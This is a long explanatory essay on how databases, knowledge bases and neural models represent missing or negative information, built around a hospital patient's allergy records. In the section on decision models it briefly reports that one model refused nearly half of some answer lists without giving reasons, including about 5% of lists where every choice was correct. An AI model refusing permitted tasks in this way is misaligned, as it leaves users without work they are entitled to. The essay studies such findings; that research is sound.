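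The doctor's programmer might try to repair the query with NOT EXISTS, which keeps a drug if no row of Mary's allergies matches it. Comparing azithromycin with the null still gives UNKNOWN, which doesn't count as a match, so the query keeps azithromycin. It also keeps every other drug in stock, including the one Mary reacted to. The original query looks equivalent but returns nothing. *No More Nulls!* (2023) warns that such surprises lead to subtle bugs.

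A query method is sound if it returns only certain answers and complete if it returns all of them. *A Formalization of SQL with Nulls* (2020) reports earlier work showing that SQL's treatment of nulls is neither. The NOT EXISTS query shows that it is unsound. A search for allergies where the substance "is penicillin or is not penicillin" shows that it is incomplete. Every substance meets this condition, but for the nurse's row SQL computes UNKNOWN OR UNKNOWN, gets UNKNOWN and leaves the row out. SQL combines the truth values of the separate conditions instead of checking whether the whole condition holds in every possible world, as certain answers require.

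*Time to Move on* (2026) argues for abandoning nulls, partly because a single marker cannot represent several types of missing information. It proposes splitting tables until each holds at most one attribute besides the identifier, so that a missing value becomes a missing row. This would remove the need for SQL's third truth value and prevent the bugs it causes, but it would not show why a row is missing. Mary, who is alive, and the patient who died abroad on an unreported date would both lack a row in the table of death dates, so the hospital would need another table to record who has died.

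Codd himself later proposed replacing the null with two marks, one for a value that is missing but applicable and one for an attribute that is inapplicable. The patient who died abroad would get the first mark and Mary the second. Neither fits a patient who has lost touch with the hospital and may or may not be alive. *Query-driven Data Completeness Management* (2014) covers this case with a third null, for fields where nobody can tell which of the other two applies. It defines the meaning of each null through the complete databases that could result from filling it in, so certain answers carry over directly:

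| Null in the date-of-death field | What the field holds in the possible worlds | Has the patient died? |
|---|---|---|
| Inapplicable | no date in any world | no |
| Missing but applicable | a date in every world | yes |
| Unclear which | a date in some worlds, none in others | unknown |

With SQL's single null, a search for patients who have a date of death misses all three, including the one who is certainly dead.

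### Unknown value and no value in Wikidata

For years, Wikidata's editors have been able to record that a property has an "unknown value" (somevalue) or "no value" (novalue). *On assessing weaker logical status claims in Wikidata cultural heritage records* (Di Pasquale, Pasqual and colleagues, 2024) quotes Wikidata's guidelines, which give the example of Elizabeth I, who has "no value" for children because she had none. Shakespeare has "unknown value" for his date of birth because he had one, but no record of it survives.

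Di Pasquale and colleagues counted unknown values and no-values in several large samples. Among about 1.1 million visual artworks, they found 106,521 unknown values, often for the artist, and only 1,969 no-values. Films and other audio-visual works had the opposite pattern, with 4,896 unknown values and 50,611 no-values. Most of these no-values seem to be right. For example, the first episode of a series has no previous episode, and a silent film has no original language.

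No-values seem less reliable for written works. The sample had 1,356, all for titles or authors, which the study attributes to untitled and anonymous documents. An untitled document has no title, but an anonymous one has an author whose name is unknown. The 18th-century work *Les amours de Cartouche*, for example, has "no value" for its author, which literally means that nobody wrote it. The study shows that editors make this mistake but does not estimate how often.

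Specialists can also confuse unknown values with no-values. Di Pasquale and colleagues' first draft grouped both under "null values". A reviewer, Maximilian Marx, pointed out that the text seemed to describe unknown values while the code seemed to count no-values. He also noticed that the draft's example of an unknown value was a no-value in Wikidata. The published version counts the two separately.

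Software could catch some of these errors. In *New constraint type for type of snak*, a request on Wikimedia's task tracker, Phabricator, a contributor asks for a way to forbid "no value" for properties such as date of birth, since everybody was born. Another replies that fictional and religious figures may have no date of birth. A warning that editors can override would probably work better than a ban.

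A mark can also mean different things in sister projects. On Wikimedia Commons, the foundation's media collection, Wikimedia staff decided to use "some value" for something that has no Wikidata entry of its own. A photographer named under the picture can therefore be recorded as "some value", and a program that read this as "unknown photographer" would be wrong.

### Codes for absence in health records

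Health-record standards can also record how people came to know, or not know, about an allergy. In HL7's format, a penicillin allergy entry marked "refuted" corresponds to explicit negation. A program can apply the rule "¬allergic(p, d) if refuted(p, d)", where p is the patient and d the drug, and answer "no" when asked whether the patient is allergic to penicillin.

The code "not asked", like a missing entry, supports only "unknown", which in an answer set means that neither the allergy nor its negation is present. But a nurse who sees "not asked" also knows to ask. If someone had asked Mary and she couldn't remember, repeating the question would achieve little and a test would make more sense. A program that reduces all these cases to "unknown" loses that guidance.

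"No known drug allergies" is harder to translate. Strictly speaking, it leaves the answer at "unknown", but a hospital may decide that a proper interview is good enough and adopt a rule:

¬allergic(p, d) if no_known_drug_allergies(p) and drug(d) and not allergic(p, d)

This treats the list of drug allergies as complete for patients with that entry and leaves it open for everyone else, including Mary. If a nurse later adds an ibuprofen allergy for one of those patients but forgets to remove the general entry, an oversight HL7 warns about, the condition "not allergic(p, d)" blocks the rule for ibuprofen. The program still answers "no" for penicillin, however, based on an interview that missed the ibuprofen allergy. Deleting the general entry, as HL7 advises, returns the other drugs to "unknown".

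### Why most negatives go unrecorded

All these notations require somebody to enter the negatives, which Reiter's assumption was meant to avoid, and nobody will ever enter most of the true ones. Fodor's *Logic Programming Negation* gives the example of a timetable with one daily train. It would need 1,439 more entries, one for each minute of the day when no train leaves.

Arnaout and colleagues compare an available knowledge base with an imaginary ideal one that contains every true statement. A negative statement is correct if its positive version is missing from the ideal knowledge base. But nobody has the ideal one, and a statement missing from the available one may still be true, so a program cannot produce reliable negatives by listing whatever is absent. Even if it could, the correct negatives would be "near-infinite" in number, and nearly all of them would be useless, such as a separate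 statement for each of several thousand minerals that Mary is not allergic to.

Universal negatives save a great deal of work, because a single "no value" for Elizabeth I's children rules out everyone who ever lived as her child. They are still rare. Arnaout and colleagues counted about 135,000 no-values in Wikidata in August 2021, and 53% of them were for two properties: "country", mostly for geographic features in Antarctica, and "follows", for works that are not sequels. In Di Pasquale and colleagues' random sample of nearly 62 million statements, unknown values and no-values together made up about one in 7,000. A plain "no value" also applies only when a property has no values at all, so it cannot record that Mary, who is allergic to latex, has no drug allergies.

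Without recorded negatives, an open-world program has little basis for answering "no". It cannot list the actors who have never won an Oscar, even if its list of winners is complete. If Mary's doctor asked whether the hospital stocks a drug that is missing from the pharmacy's inventory, the program would answer "unknown", even if the pharmacist had counted every box that morning. This error is under-closure, answering "unknown" when a complete source supports "no". Recording a negative for every drug the pharmacy lacks would fix it, as would a single recorded statement that the inventory is complete.

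## Recording where the data are complete

Once the pharmacist has recorded that the inventory is complete, a program can answer "no" for any drug that isn't in it. The program still answers "unknown" about Mary's allergies, because nobody has recorded that her allergy list is complete. Applying the closed-world assumption only to certain data in this way is called local closure. The computer scientist Amihai Motro proposed in 1989 that a database could carry declarations of completeness, and Alon Levy showed in 1996 how to check whether such declarations are enough for a particular query. The test is whether adding missing facts could change the answer. New entries on Mary's allergy list, for example, cannot affect whether the hospital stocks amoxicillin. Levy also describes the test in a patent, *System and method for obtaining complete and correct answers* (1999).

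*Approximate Query Answering in Locally Closed Databases* lists five formal versions of the idea, dating from 1989 to 2005. *Towards a Logical Reconstruction of a Theory for Locally Closed Databases*, by Denecker, Cortés-Calabuig and colleagues, defines a locally closed database as an ordinary database plus a set of local closed-world assumptions. From 2013, Fariz Darari and others adapted the approach to RDF, the standard format for publishing facts on the web.

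### Two gaps in the same list

Suppose a pharmacist interviews Mary about medicines, goes through her old prescriptions, and records that her list contains every drug allergy she has. Nobody asked about foods. The list itself has not changed and still contains only latex, but it now has a completeness statement:

Compl(allergic(Mary, x) | drug(x))

This is the notation of Darari, Nutt and colleagues, in *Completeness Statements about RDF Data Sources and Their Use for Query Answering*. The part before the bar describes the facts that the database has in full, and the part after it is a condition that limits them. To define what the statement means, let D be the available database and I an ideal one that contains every true fact. D is contained in I, so D may have gaps but no errors. The statement holds if

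{allergic(Mary, x) : I contains allergic(Mary, x) and drug(x)} ⊆ D

Since nobody has I, the program has to allow for every possible I that contains D and satisfies the recorded statements. These are the possible worlds under the open-world assumption, except those that a completeness statement rules out.

Suppose the database lists penicillin as a drug. If a permitted I contained a penicillin allergy, D would have to contain it too. D doesn't, so no permitted I contains it and the answer is "no". Some permitted I contain a peanut allergy and others don't, so the answer for peanuts is "unknown".

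| Substance | On Mary's list? | Recorded as a drug? | Is she allergic? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latex | yes | no | yes |
| Penicillin | no | yes | no |
| Peanut | no | no | unknown |
| St John's wort | no | no | unknown |

The table includes St John's wort, a herbal remedy, because people could disagree about whether it is a drug. If it is, the pharmacist's statement covers it and Mary isn't allergic to it; otherwise, she may be. The program therefore needs the scope of the statement as well as the list, and it can't answer "no" for an unclassified substance.

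### When a query's answer is complete

A query Q has a complete answer if Q(D) = Q(I), meaning the available database D gives the same result as the ideal database I. The statements guarantee completeness if this equality holds for every permitted I. There can be infinitely many permitted databases, so Darari and colleagues devised a test that needs only one invented answer.

An answer x to the query "Which drugs is Mary allergic to?" must satisfy two conditions, allergic(Mary, x) and drug(x). The test uses a hypothetical substance, s, that meets both. It then checks which of the two facts about s the completeness statements require the available database to contain. The pharmacist's statement requires allergic(Mary, s), but no statement requires drug(s), so the test fails.

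The test fails because the query could miss a drug on Mary's list, such as heparin, if nobody had classified it as a drug. A second statement, that the hospital's register of drugs is complete, would require the data to include drug(s), and the test would pass. One invented substance is enough because the test relies only on s meeting the query's conditions, so the same reasoning applies to any real answer. Darari and colleagues proved that, for basic queries, the test succeeds exactly when the statements guarantee a complete answer.

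Their example is a query for the films that Quentin Tarantino both directed and acted in. They suppose that DBpedia, a knowledge base built from Wikipedia, has a statement that it is complete for films Tarantino directed. This statement doesn't guarantee a complete answer, because it doesn't cover the casts. In May 2013, DBpedia was missing Tarantino's role as Mr. Brown in *Reservoir Dogs*.

This test uses only the query and the statements. The method in *Completeness and Soundness Guarantees for Conjunctive SPARQL Queries over RDF Data Sources*, by Darari, Nutt and colleagues, also uses the stored facts. Suppose Wikidata has statements that it is complete for the founding members of the European Union and for the official languages of Belgium, France, Germany, Italy, Luxembourg and the Netherlands. A user asks for the founders' official languages. The earlier test cannot confirm that the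 answer is complete, because without the stored facts the founders could be other countries. The newer method looks up the founders, finds these six, and then confirms that the languages of each are complete. The question about penicillin also needs a lookup, because the pharmacist's statement applies only if the database records penicillin as a drug.

### Why "not" needs a complete list

In a query without negation, a missing fact can only cause missed answers, but in a query with negation it can also produce a wrong one. Suppose a doctor asks which drugs in stock Mary is *not* allergic to. If the inventory omits azithromycin, the doctor loses one option, but if the allergy list omits Mary's penicillin allergy, the program offers penicillin. The doctor can therefore trust the suggestions even if the inventory is incomplete, as long as the allergy list, which the negated part of the query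 uses, is complete.

This matters particularly on the web, where people usually treat RDF data as open but its query language, SPARQL, usually treats the same data as closed (Darari, Razniewski and Nutt, 2014, *Bridging the Semantic Gap between RDF and SPARQL using Completeness Statements*). A SPARQL query for countries that did not found the European Union returns Spain because Spain is not among the recorded founders. The answer is correct, but only a complete list of founders can guarantee it. In another example, from the paper on soundness guarantees, a small database lists no languages for Singapore, so a search for countries where English is not an official language wrongly returns Singapore.

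### Statements from people and from counts

People already publish many completeness statements in ordinary language. The same paper counts about 52,000 on the film database IMDb, where editors verify that a cast list is complete, about 15,000 Wikipedia pages with phrases such as "complete list of", and about 2,200 pages with completeness information on OpenStreetMap. A program can't use these statements until somebody translates them into a formal notation.

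COOL-WD, a website for adding completeness statements to Wikidata, let users do this with a click. Next to each property of an item was a grey question mark, which a user could turn into a green tick. According to Prasojo, Darari and colleagues, in *Managing and Consuming Completeness Information for Wikidata Using COOL-WD*, the site had about 10,000 statements in 2016. Most were imports:

- About 7,600 came from Wikidata's "no value" marks. Elizabeth I's "no value" for children amounts to a statement that her empty list of children is complete.
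- About 2,200 came from matching the number of children in a Wikipedia biography with the number in Wikidata.
- About 900 came from paid workers, at roughly 10 cents each. The workers only checked whether a limited set of web pages contained further values, because the researchers who hired them thought it too difficult to ask for evidence of completeness.

The second method uses counts stated in text. If a biography says that Barack Obama has two children and Wikidata lists two, the list is probably complete. Researchers wrote 30 text patterns such as "X has Y children", found about 124,000 matches and kept the roughly 84,000 that looked most reliable, of which 94% were correct. Razniewski, Arnaout and colleagues (2024) report in *Completeness, Recall, and Negation in Open-world Knowledge Bases* that only 2.65% of the people with an extracted count had a complete list of children in Wikidata,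 so the method is better at finding incomplete lists than at confirming complete ones.

The 94% is the accuracy of the counts, which is not quite the same as the accuracy of the completeness statements. A biography might mention "two children" from a second marriage, while Wikidata lists only those two and omits a third child from the first marriage. The numbers would match, and the program would wrongly mark the list as complete.

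### Estimates of completeness

Where nobody has stated a count, a program can look for hints in the text. "Marie Curie brought her daughters Irène and Eve to school" suggests that Curie had no other children, because a writer would normally indicate if there were more. Razniewski and colleagues report F1 scores of 45–75% for classifiers that learn to recognise such sentences. F1 combines precision, here the share of "complete" verdicts that are right, with recall, the share of complete cases that the program finds:

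F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Other methods use only the knowledge base. The simplest is the partial completeness assumption: if a source has one value of an attribute, it has them all. This works well for birthplaces, since a person has only one. For Mary it is dangerous. Her list contains latex, so the assumption closes it and the answer about penicillin becomes "no". A patient with an empty list would still get "unknown", although the two patients may have had exactly the same interview. (Developers also use closure rules of this kind to train neural models of knowledge graphs.)

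More cautious methods combine several signals, such as whether the number of values has stopped changing between editions or whether the subject is famous enough to have a long Wikipedia article. A program learns from examples which combinations predict completeness. In tests on Wikidata and another knowledge base, YAGO, this approach had F1 scores of 90–100% on nine of ten attributes. The exception was spouses, because it was still hard to tell whether a person had been married to anyone else.

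A related method looks for attributes that every member of a class must have. It can infer, for instance, that people born before a certain time must have a date of death. A blank date for someone born in 1850 then means the value is missing, whereas for Mary it means there is none. The method had a precision of 80% but found only 40% of such attributes.

Statisticians can also estimate how many members a whole class lacks, much as biologists estimate the fish in a pond by marking some and seeing how many they catch again. If a knowledge base has D members of a class, and a sample of recent edits mentions n of them, f₁ exactly once, then the estimated true number is

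N = D / (1 − f₁/n)

With 180 recorded members, 100 in the sample and 10 that appear only once, the estimate is 180 / 0.9 = 200, so about 20 are missing. If every member in the sample appeared only once, there would be no sign that the class was close to complete, and the estimate would be infinite. On Wikidata, estimators of this type converged to the true number for five of the eight classes tested. They don't identify the missing members, so they can give reason to doubt "no" answers but can't show which are wrong. Razniewski and colleagues recommend using statistical properties only when stated counts, texts and comparisons within the knowledge base don't help.

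### Negatives worth storing

A complete list implies a negative statement about everything not on it, and nobody would ever ask about most of these. A knowledge base that is mostly open can instead find and store a small number of interesting negatives. For example, it is worth recording that Stephen Hawking never won the Nobel Prize in Physics, because he was such a famous physicist, but hardly worth recording that he never won an Oscar.

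Arnaout and colleagues find candidates by comparing a person with similar people, or peers. For Hawking, the peers might be other famous physicists. The program collects the facts recorded about the peers, counts how many peers share each fact, and removes any facts also recorded for Hawking. The remaining facts are ones we might have expected to be true of Hawking. Many peers have a Nobel Prize in Physics and few or none have an Oscar, so the Nobel Prize ranks higher. The ranking also depends on how well known the prize is and how well it fits the text of Hawking's Wikipedia article.

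The method can wrongly negate a fact expected of Hawking that is true but missing from the data. When crowd workers judged 1,000 of the method's negatives about people, organisations and literary works, they found 63% correct, 31% incorrect and 6% ambiguous. Most errors came from gaps in Wikidata. Under the partial completeness assumption, the program infers that a person did not win an award only if they have another award on record, so it avoids people whose awards nobody has entered. In a manual check of 200 statements about people, 84% were correct with this restriction and 57% without it. However, the restriction prevents the program from finding people who have no awards at all.

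Choosing better peers also reduces errors. The program can compare a person with an ordered group, such as previous winners of the same prize, instead of with people who are similar in general. It can then state that Olivia Colman is not a US citizen, "unlike 5 of the previous 6 winners" of the Oscars for best actor and actress. For statements about people, this raised the share of correct negatives from 81% to 91%.

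Accuracy alone is a poor measure of these methods. Razniewski and colleagues describe a baseline that treats everything missing as false. It was right 93% of the time, but less than 7% of its statements were interesting. It typically produced statements such as "Stephen Hawking's capital is not Paris". A negative statement is interesting when the positive fact would have been plausible, but a plausible fact is also more likely to be true but unrecorded, so the negatives most worth storing are the hardest to get right.

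The method can also group negatives. It might replace "Einstein did not study at Harvard", "at Stanford" and "at MIT" with "Einstein did not study at any US university". "Mary has no drug allergy" has the same form. Such a statement is false if the data omit even one exception. Crowd workers judged only 57% of the grouped statements correct, with 23% incorrect and 20% uncertain. Arnaout and colleagues advise having human editors review automatically inferred negatives before accepting them. Medical records should require at least this review.

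### Open rules and closed lists

Local closure also changes what a program can derive from rules, and it can support a "yes" as well as a "no". Suppose that, under an OWL rule, every patient on the ward has a doctor on the staff list, but Mary's record names no doctor. If the staff list is open, the program can conclude only that Mary has some doctor. If the list is closed and contains only Dr Okafor, it can conclude that Okafor is Mary's doctor. If the closed list is empty, the data contradict the rule. Logicians call a relation with a complete list a closed predicate.

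Many publishers of RDF data check them with SHACL, the Shapes Constraint Language, a standard of the World Wide Web Consortium. SHACL describes the form that a record should have, and a program called a validator reports records that don't fit. A hospital could require every patient's record to include at least one allergy review:

```
:PatientShape a sh:NodeShape ;
  sh:targetClass :Patient ;
  sh:property [ sh:path :allergyReview ;
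                sh:minCount 1 ] .
```

Suppose the rule is that every patient has a review, and Mary's record has none. A SHACL validator reports an error, because it checks what somebody has entered. An OWL program would instead infer that a review exists somewhere, because it derives what must be true.

When the rules and the validator are used on the same data, their order matters. If the validator runs first, it reports the missing doctor in Mary's record, even though the rule guarantees that she has one. If it runs after the rules and accepts the unnamed doctor they imply, it doesn't report that a name is missing. A designer can avoid this by specifying which relations need a named value in the data and which may rely on the rules.

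A record can also pass validation because data are missing. A constraint that no patient may receive a drug they are allergic to will accept a penicillin prescription for Mary if her penicillin allergy is missing from the record. To rely on the result, the hospital needs a completeness statement for her drug allergies, and SHACL can at least require one to be present. SHACL's keyword "closed" forbids a record from having properties that the shape doesn't mention, but it doesn't show whether the values are complete.

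### Who vouches for the statement, and for how long

A false completeness statement causes over-closure. If Mary forgot to mention a penicillin reaction, the pharmacist's statement changes the answer from a correct "unknown" to a wrong "no". In their 2013 framework, Darari and colleagues assume that a domain expert knows enough to make such statements. One could ask for evidence that the expert is right, then for evidence that this evidence is complete, and so on.

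Checking a database against a better source leaves open whether that source is complete. *Relative Information Completeness* defines a database as complete for a query relative to "master data", a trusted collection that an organisation maintains. The database is complete if no addition that the master data permit would change the answer. A hospital might check Mary's list against a national register in this way, but the definition treats the master data as closed, so the check would still succeed if her reaction had never reached the register.

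For some subjects, the regress ends with an authority that decides the facts, as the Swiss state does with its 26 cantons. No authority decides what a person is allergic to, so the practical alternative is to make the completeness statement traceable. COOL-WD stores the author, date and source of each such statement, and when it reports that a query's answer is complete, it shows the statements that support this result. With similar records, a pharmacist who doubts the "no" for penicillin could find out who interviewed Mary and what they asked.

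Completeness is also hard to judge for vague attributes. Prasojo and colleagues give the example of "medical condition", where people may disagree about what counts as a value. Nobody can say whether a list of Mary's conditions is complete without first deciding whether it should include a cold she had last winter. A guideline can settle this, as IMDb's does for cast lists, but the completeness statement then means "complete according to the guideline".

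A correct completeness statement can become false even if no one changes the database. The paper on soundness guarantees includes a statement that the data are complete for the official languages of the United States, with none listed. In March 2025 an executive order designated English as the official language, so the old statement would now support a wrong "no". Stored negatives have the same problem, as with "Leonardo DiCaprio has never won an Oscar", which was true until 2016.

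Razniewski and colleagues credit *Completeness Management for RDF Data Sources* (Darari, Nutt and colleagues, 2018) with a partial remedy, which is to give each completeness statement a date up to which it is valid. The program can then report that Mary had no penicillin allergy as of that date, but someone has to decide how far to trust the statement afterwards. If a list of Einstein's own publications was complete in 2018, it is probably still complete, while a list of books about him is probably not. Mary's allergy list is more like the second, because people can develop an allergy to a drug they previously took safely. Her hospital could let the statement expire after a fixed period, or after each new course of antibiotics, and the program would then return "unknown" until someone asked her again.

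## What a neural network's output can say when nothing fits

A symbolic program can answer "unknown" about Mary's penicillin allergy because its designer made "unknown" one of the possible replies. A neural network that picks from a list of candidates can't give that answer unless someone adds it to the list. The usual way of turning the network's scores into probabilities also hides when every candidate is bad.

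### Why softmax cannot reject every option

Suppose a network scores the three antibiotics in stock, azithromycin, doxycycline and clindamycin, for Mary's infection. If the scores are 2, 1 and 0, softmax gives probabilities of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Now suppose all three drugs are useless against this infection and the scores are −8, −9 and −10. The exponentials shrink to 0.000335, 0.000123 and 0.000045, but softmax divides each by their sum, 0.000504, so the probabilities are again 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09.

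Adding a number c to every score multiplies every exponential by exp(c), which cancels out:

exp(zᵢ + c) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ + c) = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

The probabilities therefore depend only on the gaps between the scores. The raw scores aren't a reliable way to tell whether any drug is good either. Training uses only the probabilities, so it doesn't constrain the overall level of the scores, and a network could learn to score good drugs around −8 and useless ones around 2. Equal probabilities of one third each could mean that all the drugs are useless or that all are equally good.

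*When Multiple Choices Are Correct* (Munot, 2026) tested three commercial "decision models": TypeSafe AI's Jev, Liquid AI's d1 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna Decisions. These models return a probability for each choice on a list instead of writing text. When no choice was correct, the average probability of the top choice was between 0.49 and 0.87, depending on the model and the dataset. Jev and d1 answered every list. Luna Decisions can refuse, and it refused nearly half of the lists of randomly drawn choices. It gave no reason for refusing, and it also refused about 5% of the lists on which every choice was correct.

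A designer can add a "none" option with a fixed score of 0:

| Scores of the drugs | Azithromycin | Doxycycline | Clindamycin | None |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 1, 0 | 0.61 | 0.22 | 0.08 | 0.08 |
| −8, −9, −10 | 0.0003 | 0.0001 | 0.00005 | 0.9995 |

The absolute level of the scores now matters, because the drugs compete with the fixed score for "none" as well as with each other. The network has to learn what that score means from examples in which "none" is the right answer. Adding the option to a network trained without it would make the drugs compete with an arbitrary number.

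The alternative is to ask a separate yes/no question about each drug. The sigmoid function, σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z)), turns each score into its own probability, and these don't have to add up to one. Scores of 2, 1 and 0 become 0.88, 0.73 and 0.50, while −8, −9 and −10 all become less than 0.0004. The network can thus reject every drug or accept several. (Each sigmoid equals a softmax between one drug and a "none" option with score 0.)

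The drawback is that the network scores each candidate independently of the others. Deußer, Sparrenberg and Sifa (2026), in *Evaluating and Benchmarking the System One Model Jev*, asked Jev and two open-weight models about 28 emotions one at a time. Usually only one or two emotions apply to a text, but all three models output "yes" too often. A cut-off of 0.5 between yes and no is also unreliable. In Munot's tests, which used lists with several correct choices, the cut-off that most often recovered exactly the right set ranged from 0.05 to 0.63, depending on the model and the dataset.

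Leaving out an "uncertain" option can also change a decision. Porcedda (2026), in *Jev thinks "I don't know", but doesn't say it*, gave Jev statements whose exact probability was known. When the only options were "True" and "False", Jev's probabilities were off by 0.24 on average, compared with 0.08 in Jev's separate format for yes/no judgments. Porcedda attributes the larger error to Jev giving some weight to "uncertain", which the two-option format removes before rescaling the rest. In one worked example, the weights are 0.40 for true, 0.37 for uncertain and 0.23 for false. Without "uncertain", the probability of "True" becomes 0.40 / (0.40 + 0.23), or about 0.63.

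Suppose a wrong action carries a loss of 100 and asking a person carries a loss of 45. Given only a probability of 0.63 that a statement is true, a program would act as if it were true, because the expected loss is 37. If the program keeps the uncertain share, the probability of truth could be anywhere from 0.40 to 0.77. The expected loss could then be as high as 60 for acting on "true" and 77 for acting on "false", so asking a person is safer. Porcedda inferred the uncertain share by fitting a curve to Jev's answers on a ten-level scale. The curve describes the distortion in those answers well, but another mechanism could produce the same distortion.

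### Reserved outputs, thresholds and words

The "none" option is a reserved output, a label that the network can return instead of an ordinary answer. SQuAD 2.0, a set of reading questions from 2018, was an influential early test of such labels. It mixed answerable questions with deliberately misleading unanswerable ones (Madhusudhan, Yadav and Lacoste, 2026, *Knowing When Not to Answer*). Google's language model BERT handled these by treating a marker at the start of the input as the "no answer" choice. It returned a phrase from the text only if the phrase's score beat the marker's by a set margin. Similarly, the image detector DETR, which Facebook researchers published in 2020, makes 100 predictions for every picture and labels the surplus ones "no object".

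A reserved output can express any of the five kinds of missing answer, but its meaning comes from the examples used in training. In SQuAD 2.0, "no answer" means that the paragraph doesn't answer the question. If the question is when Mary reacted to penicillin, a paragraph that never mentions a reaction and one that says she never had one would both get that label, so it doesn't distinguish an unknown fact from a false premise. "None of these" means "no solution" if the list contains every drug in stock. To distinguish a date of death that doesn't exist because the patient is alive from one that wasn't reported, the designer needs two labels and training examples of both.

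A confidence threshold needs no new label. The program returns the top candidate only if its probability exceeds a limit, say 0.7, and otherwise declines to answer. *Dr. No* (Hasanov, Renzulli and colleagues, 2026) lists other signals that developers compare with a limit, including how evenly the probability is spread and the model's stated confidence. Whatever the signal, the threshold can express only "unknown", meaning that the network isn't sure. It can't convey that Mary has no date of death or that no treatment for her infection is in stock.

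With softmax, a threshold may not detect that nothing fits. Before the "none" option is added, a threshold of 0.6 accepts azithromycin in both rows of scores above, and a threshold of 0.7 rejects it in both. Thresholds can also reject correct answers. Munot asked the decision models which of ten passages support the answer to who is older, Maria Sharapova or Chanda Rubin. The answer requires both players' birth dates, which are in separate passages, but every model gave one passage more than 0.90 and the other less than 0.10. A threshold of 0.25, the example in TypeSafe's documentation, would discard one of the two required passages.

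Confidence thresholds can improve on accepting whatever a model answers. Madhusudhan and colleagues made exam questions unanswerable by, for example, masking part of the picture. With a standard prompt, GPT-5 declined about 5% of these questions and Claude Sonnet 4.5 about 1%, and simple confidence thresholds did better. Hasanov and colleagues found that thresholds remained competitive with their own method, which alters a model's internal signals, when the right answer was missing from the options. Thresholds did worse when the question didn't match the picture. A threshold works to the extent that the lack of an answer makes the model less confident, and a designer has to test this for each kind of unanswerable question.

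Words are the most expressive remedy. A language model must always produce some next token, but its tokens can form "Mary is alive, so she has no date of death" as easily as "I don't know". They can express all five cases, including the scope of a failed search ("no drug in stock"). Training determines how likely the model is to produce the right sentence, and it may produce a false one instead.

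### When the right option is missing

A model given a way to decline may not use it. In Munot's tests, the decision models chose "none of the above" for 93–100% of the lists when the other choices were drawn at random from elsewhere in the dataset. They did much worse on European Court of Human Rights cases, where they had to choose which of ten articles of the human rights convention a state had violated. When the right answer was none of the ten, the models chose it in only 7–37% of cases. Random choices are easy to dismiss because they are off-topic, but an article can be relevant to a case even if the state didn't violate it.

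*Open-weight vision-language models remain unreliable for agricultural image understanding across 372 datasets* (2025) warns that tests with implausible wrong options overstate how well models detect a missing answer. It also compares how often each model answers "none of the above" when the right class is missing and when it is listed. The comparison matters because a model that always gave that answer would score perfectly if tested only on questions where the right class is missing.

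Missing knowledge explains only part of the failure. In *Penalty-Framed No-Valid-Option MCQA*, Kim and Jung (2026) removed the right option from 1,118 ten-option mathematics questions. They told nine models to abstain if no option was valid, and deducted a point for a wrong choice but not for abstaining. GPT-5 still chose a wrong option 11.6% of the time, Claude Sonnet 5 20.7%, and the weakest model 52.2%. On questions that a model had answered correctly in every run with the right option present, the rates barely fell, to 10.2% for GPT-5 and 19.4% for Claude Sonnet 5.

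The wording of the prompt made a large difference. On questions it could solve, Gemini 3.0 Flash chose a wrong option 31% of the time when the prompt mentioned only the penalty, but 9% when the prompt said that every option might be wrong. Doubling the penalty had almost no effect. This suggests that the models normally answer as if one option must be right, much as Kaplan's user assumed the course had taken place.

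Wang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *When No Answer Is Correct*, found the same dependence on prompting in questions about videos. With the right answer removed, eleven models chose an added "none of the above" for 8–41% of the questions. When the prompt only asked them to choose an option, none of them rejected the options more than 2.4% of the time. Asking one model, Qwen3-VL, to check each option step by step raised its rate of choosing "none of the above" from 17% to 48% but lowered its accuracy on ordinary questions from 67% to 64%. Showing models more frames of the video made them more accurate on ordinary questions but less likely to detect a missing answer. Many of the models in these studies are small or no longer the newest, so the exact rates will soon be out of date.

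Familiar names make the problem worse. *Large Language Models Systematically Favor Popular Options* (2026) reports that on one dataset, the small model Qwen2.5-7B chose "None of the Above" only 3.2% of the time when it was the correct answer, and picked a popular name in 67.5% of cases.

The wording of the label also makes a small difference. *SATA-BENCH* (2025) tested a procedure in which a model selects options until it chooses a stopping option. Models made completely correct selections one or two percentage points more often when the stopping option was "None of the above" than when it was "I don't know". With "I don't know", they tended to select too many options. This fits the meanings of the two phrases, because "None of the above" is a claim about the remaining options, which a model can make even when it knows the subject well.

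### Knowledge-graph embeddings

A knowledge graph stores each fact as a triple of a head, a relation and a tail, such as (Mary, allergicTo, latex). An embedding model represents every entity and relation as a vector, a list of numbers, and uses the vectors to score how plausible a triple is. Developers use the scores to suggest missing facts. Sousa (2025), in *Improving Knowledge Graph Embeddings through Contrastive Learning with Negative Statements*, gives the scoring rule of a simple model called TransE:

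f(h, r, t) = −‖h + r − t‖

The score is highest, at zero, when the head's vector plus the relation's vector equals the tail's vector. Real vectors can have a thousand numbers, but this example uses two. If Mary is (1, 2) and allergicTo is (3, 1), their sum is (4, 3). Latex at (4, 3) scores 0, penicillin at (7, 7) is 5 units away and scores −5, and peanut at (4, 13) scores −10. Another model, DistMult, multiplies the head, relation and tail vectors number by number and adds up the products.

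The vectors start out random, and training adjusts them to raise the scores of recorded triples and lower the scores of "negative samples." Since knowledge graphs contain few negative facts, training generates these samples by replacing the head or tail of a recorded triple with random entities and keeping the results that aren't in the graph. *How Many and How Much?* (Moon, 2026) reports that developers typically use 128 or 256 negative samples for each recorded fact. For example, penicillin may replace latex in (Mary, allergicTo, latex). Although nobody has recorded whether Mary is allergic to penicillin, training lowers the score of (Mary, allergicTo, penicillin) just as it would if an allergist had ruled the allergy out.

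A milder method requires only that recorded facts score higher than unrecorded ones. *A Review of Relational Machine Learning for Knowledge Graphs* (Nickel, Murphy and colleagues, 2015) gives the penalty as max(1 + f′ − f, 0), where f is the score of the recorded triple and f′ that of the negative sample. If the recorded latex allergy scores 0 and the unrecorded penicillin allergy scores −0.4, the penalty is 0.6, and training widens the gap until it is at least 1. The model still learns to rate the penicillin allergy as less plausible because nobody recorded it, although the method no longer treats the allergy as false.

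To answer (Mary, allergicTo, ?), the program scores every entity and returns the one with the highest score, a procedure that *Enhancing Knowledge Graph Completion with GNN Distillation and Probabilistic Interaction Modeling* (2025) describes as standard. Latex is already known, so the program excludes it and returns penicillin, which scores −5. It would still return penicillin if penicillin scored −500 and peanut scored −1,000. If asked for Mary's place of death, it would name a town.

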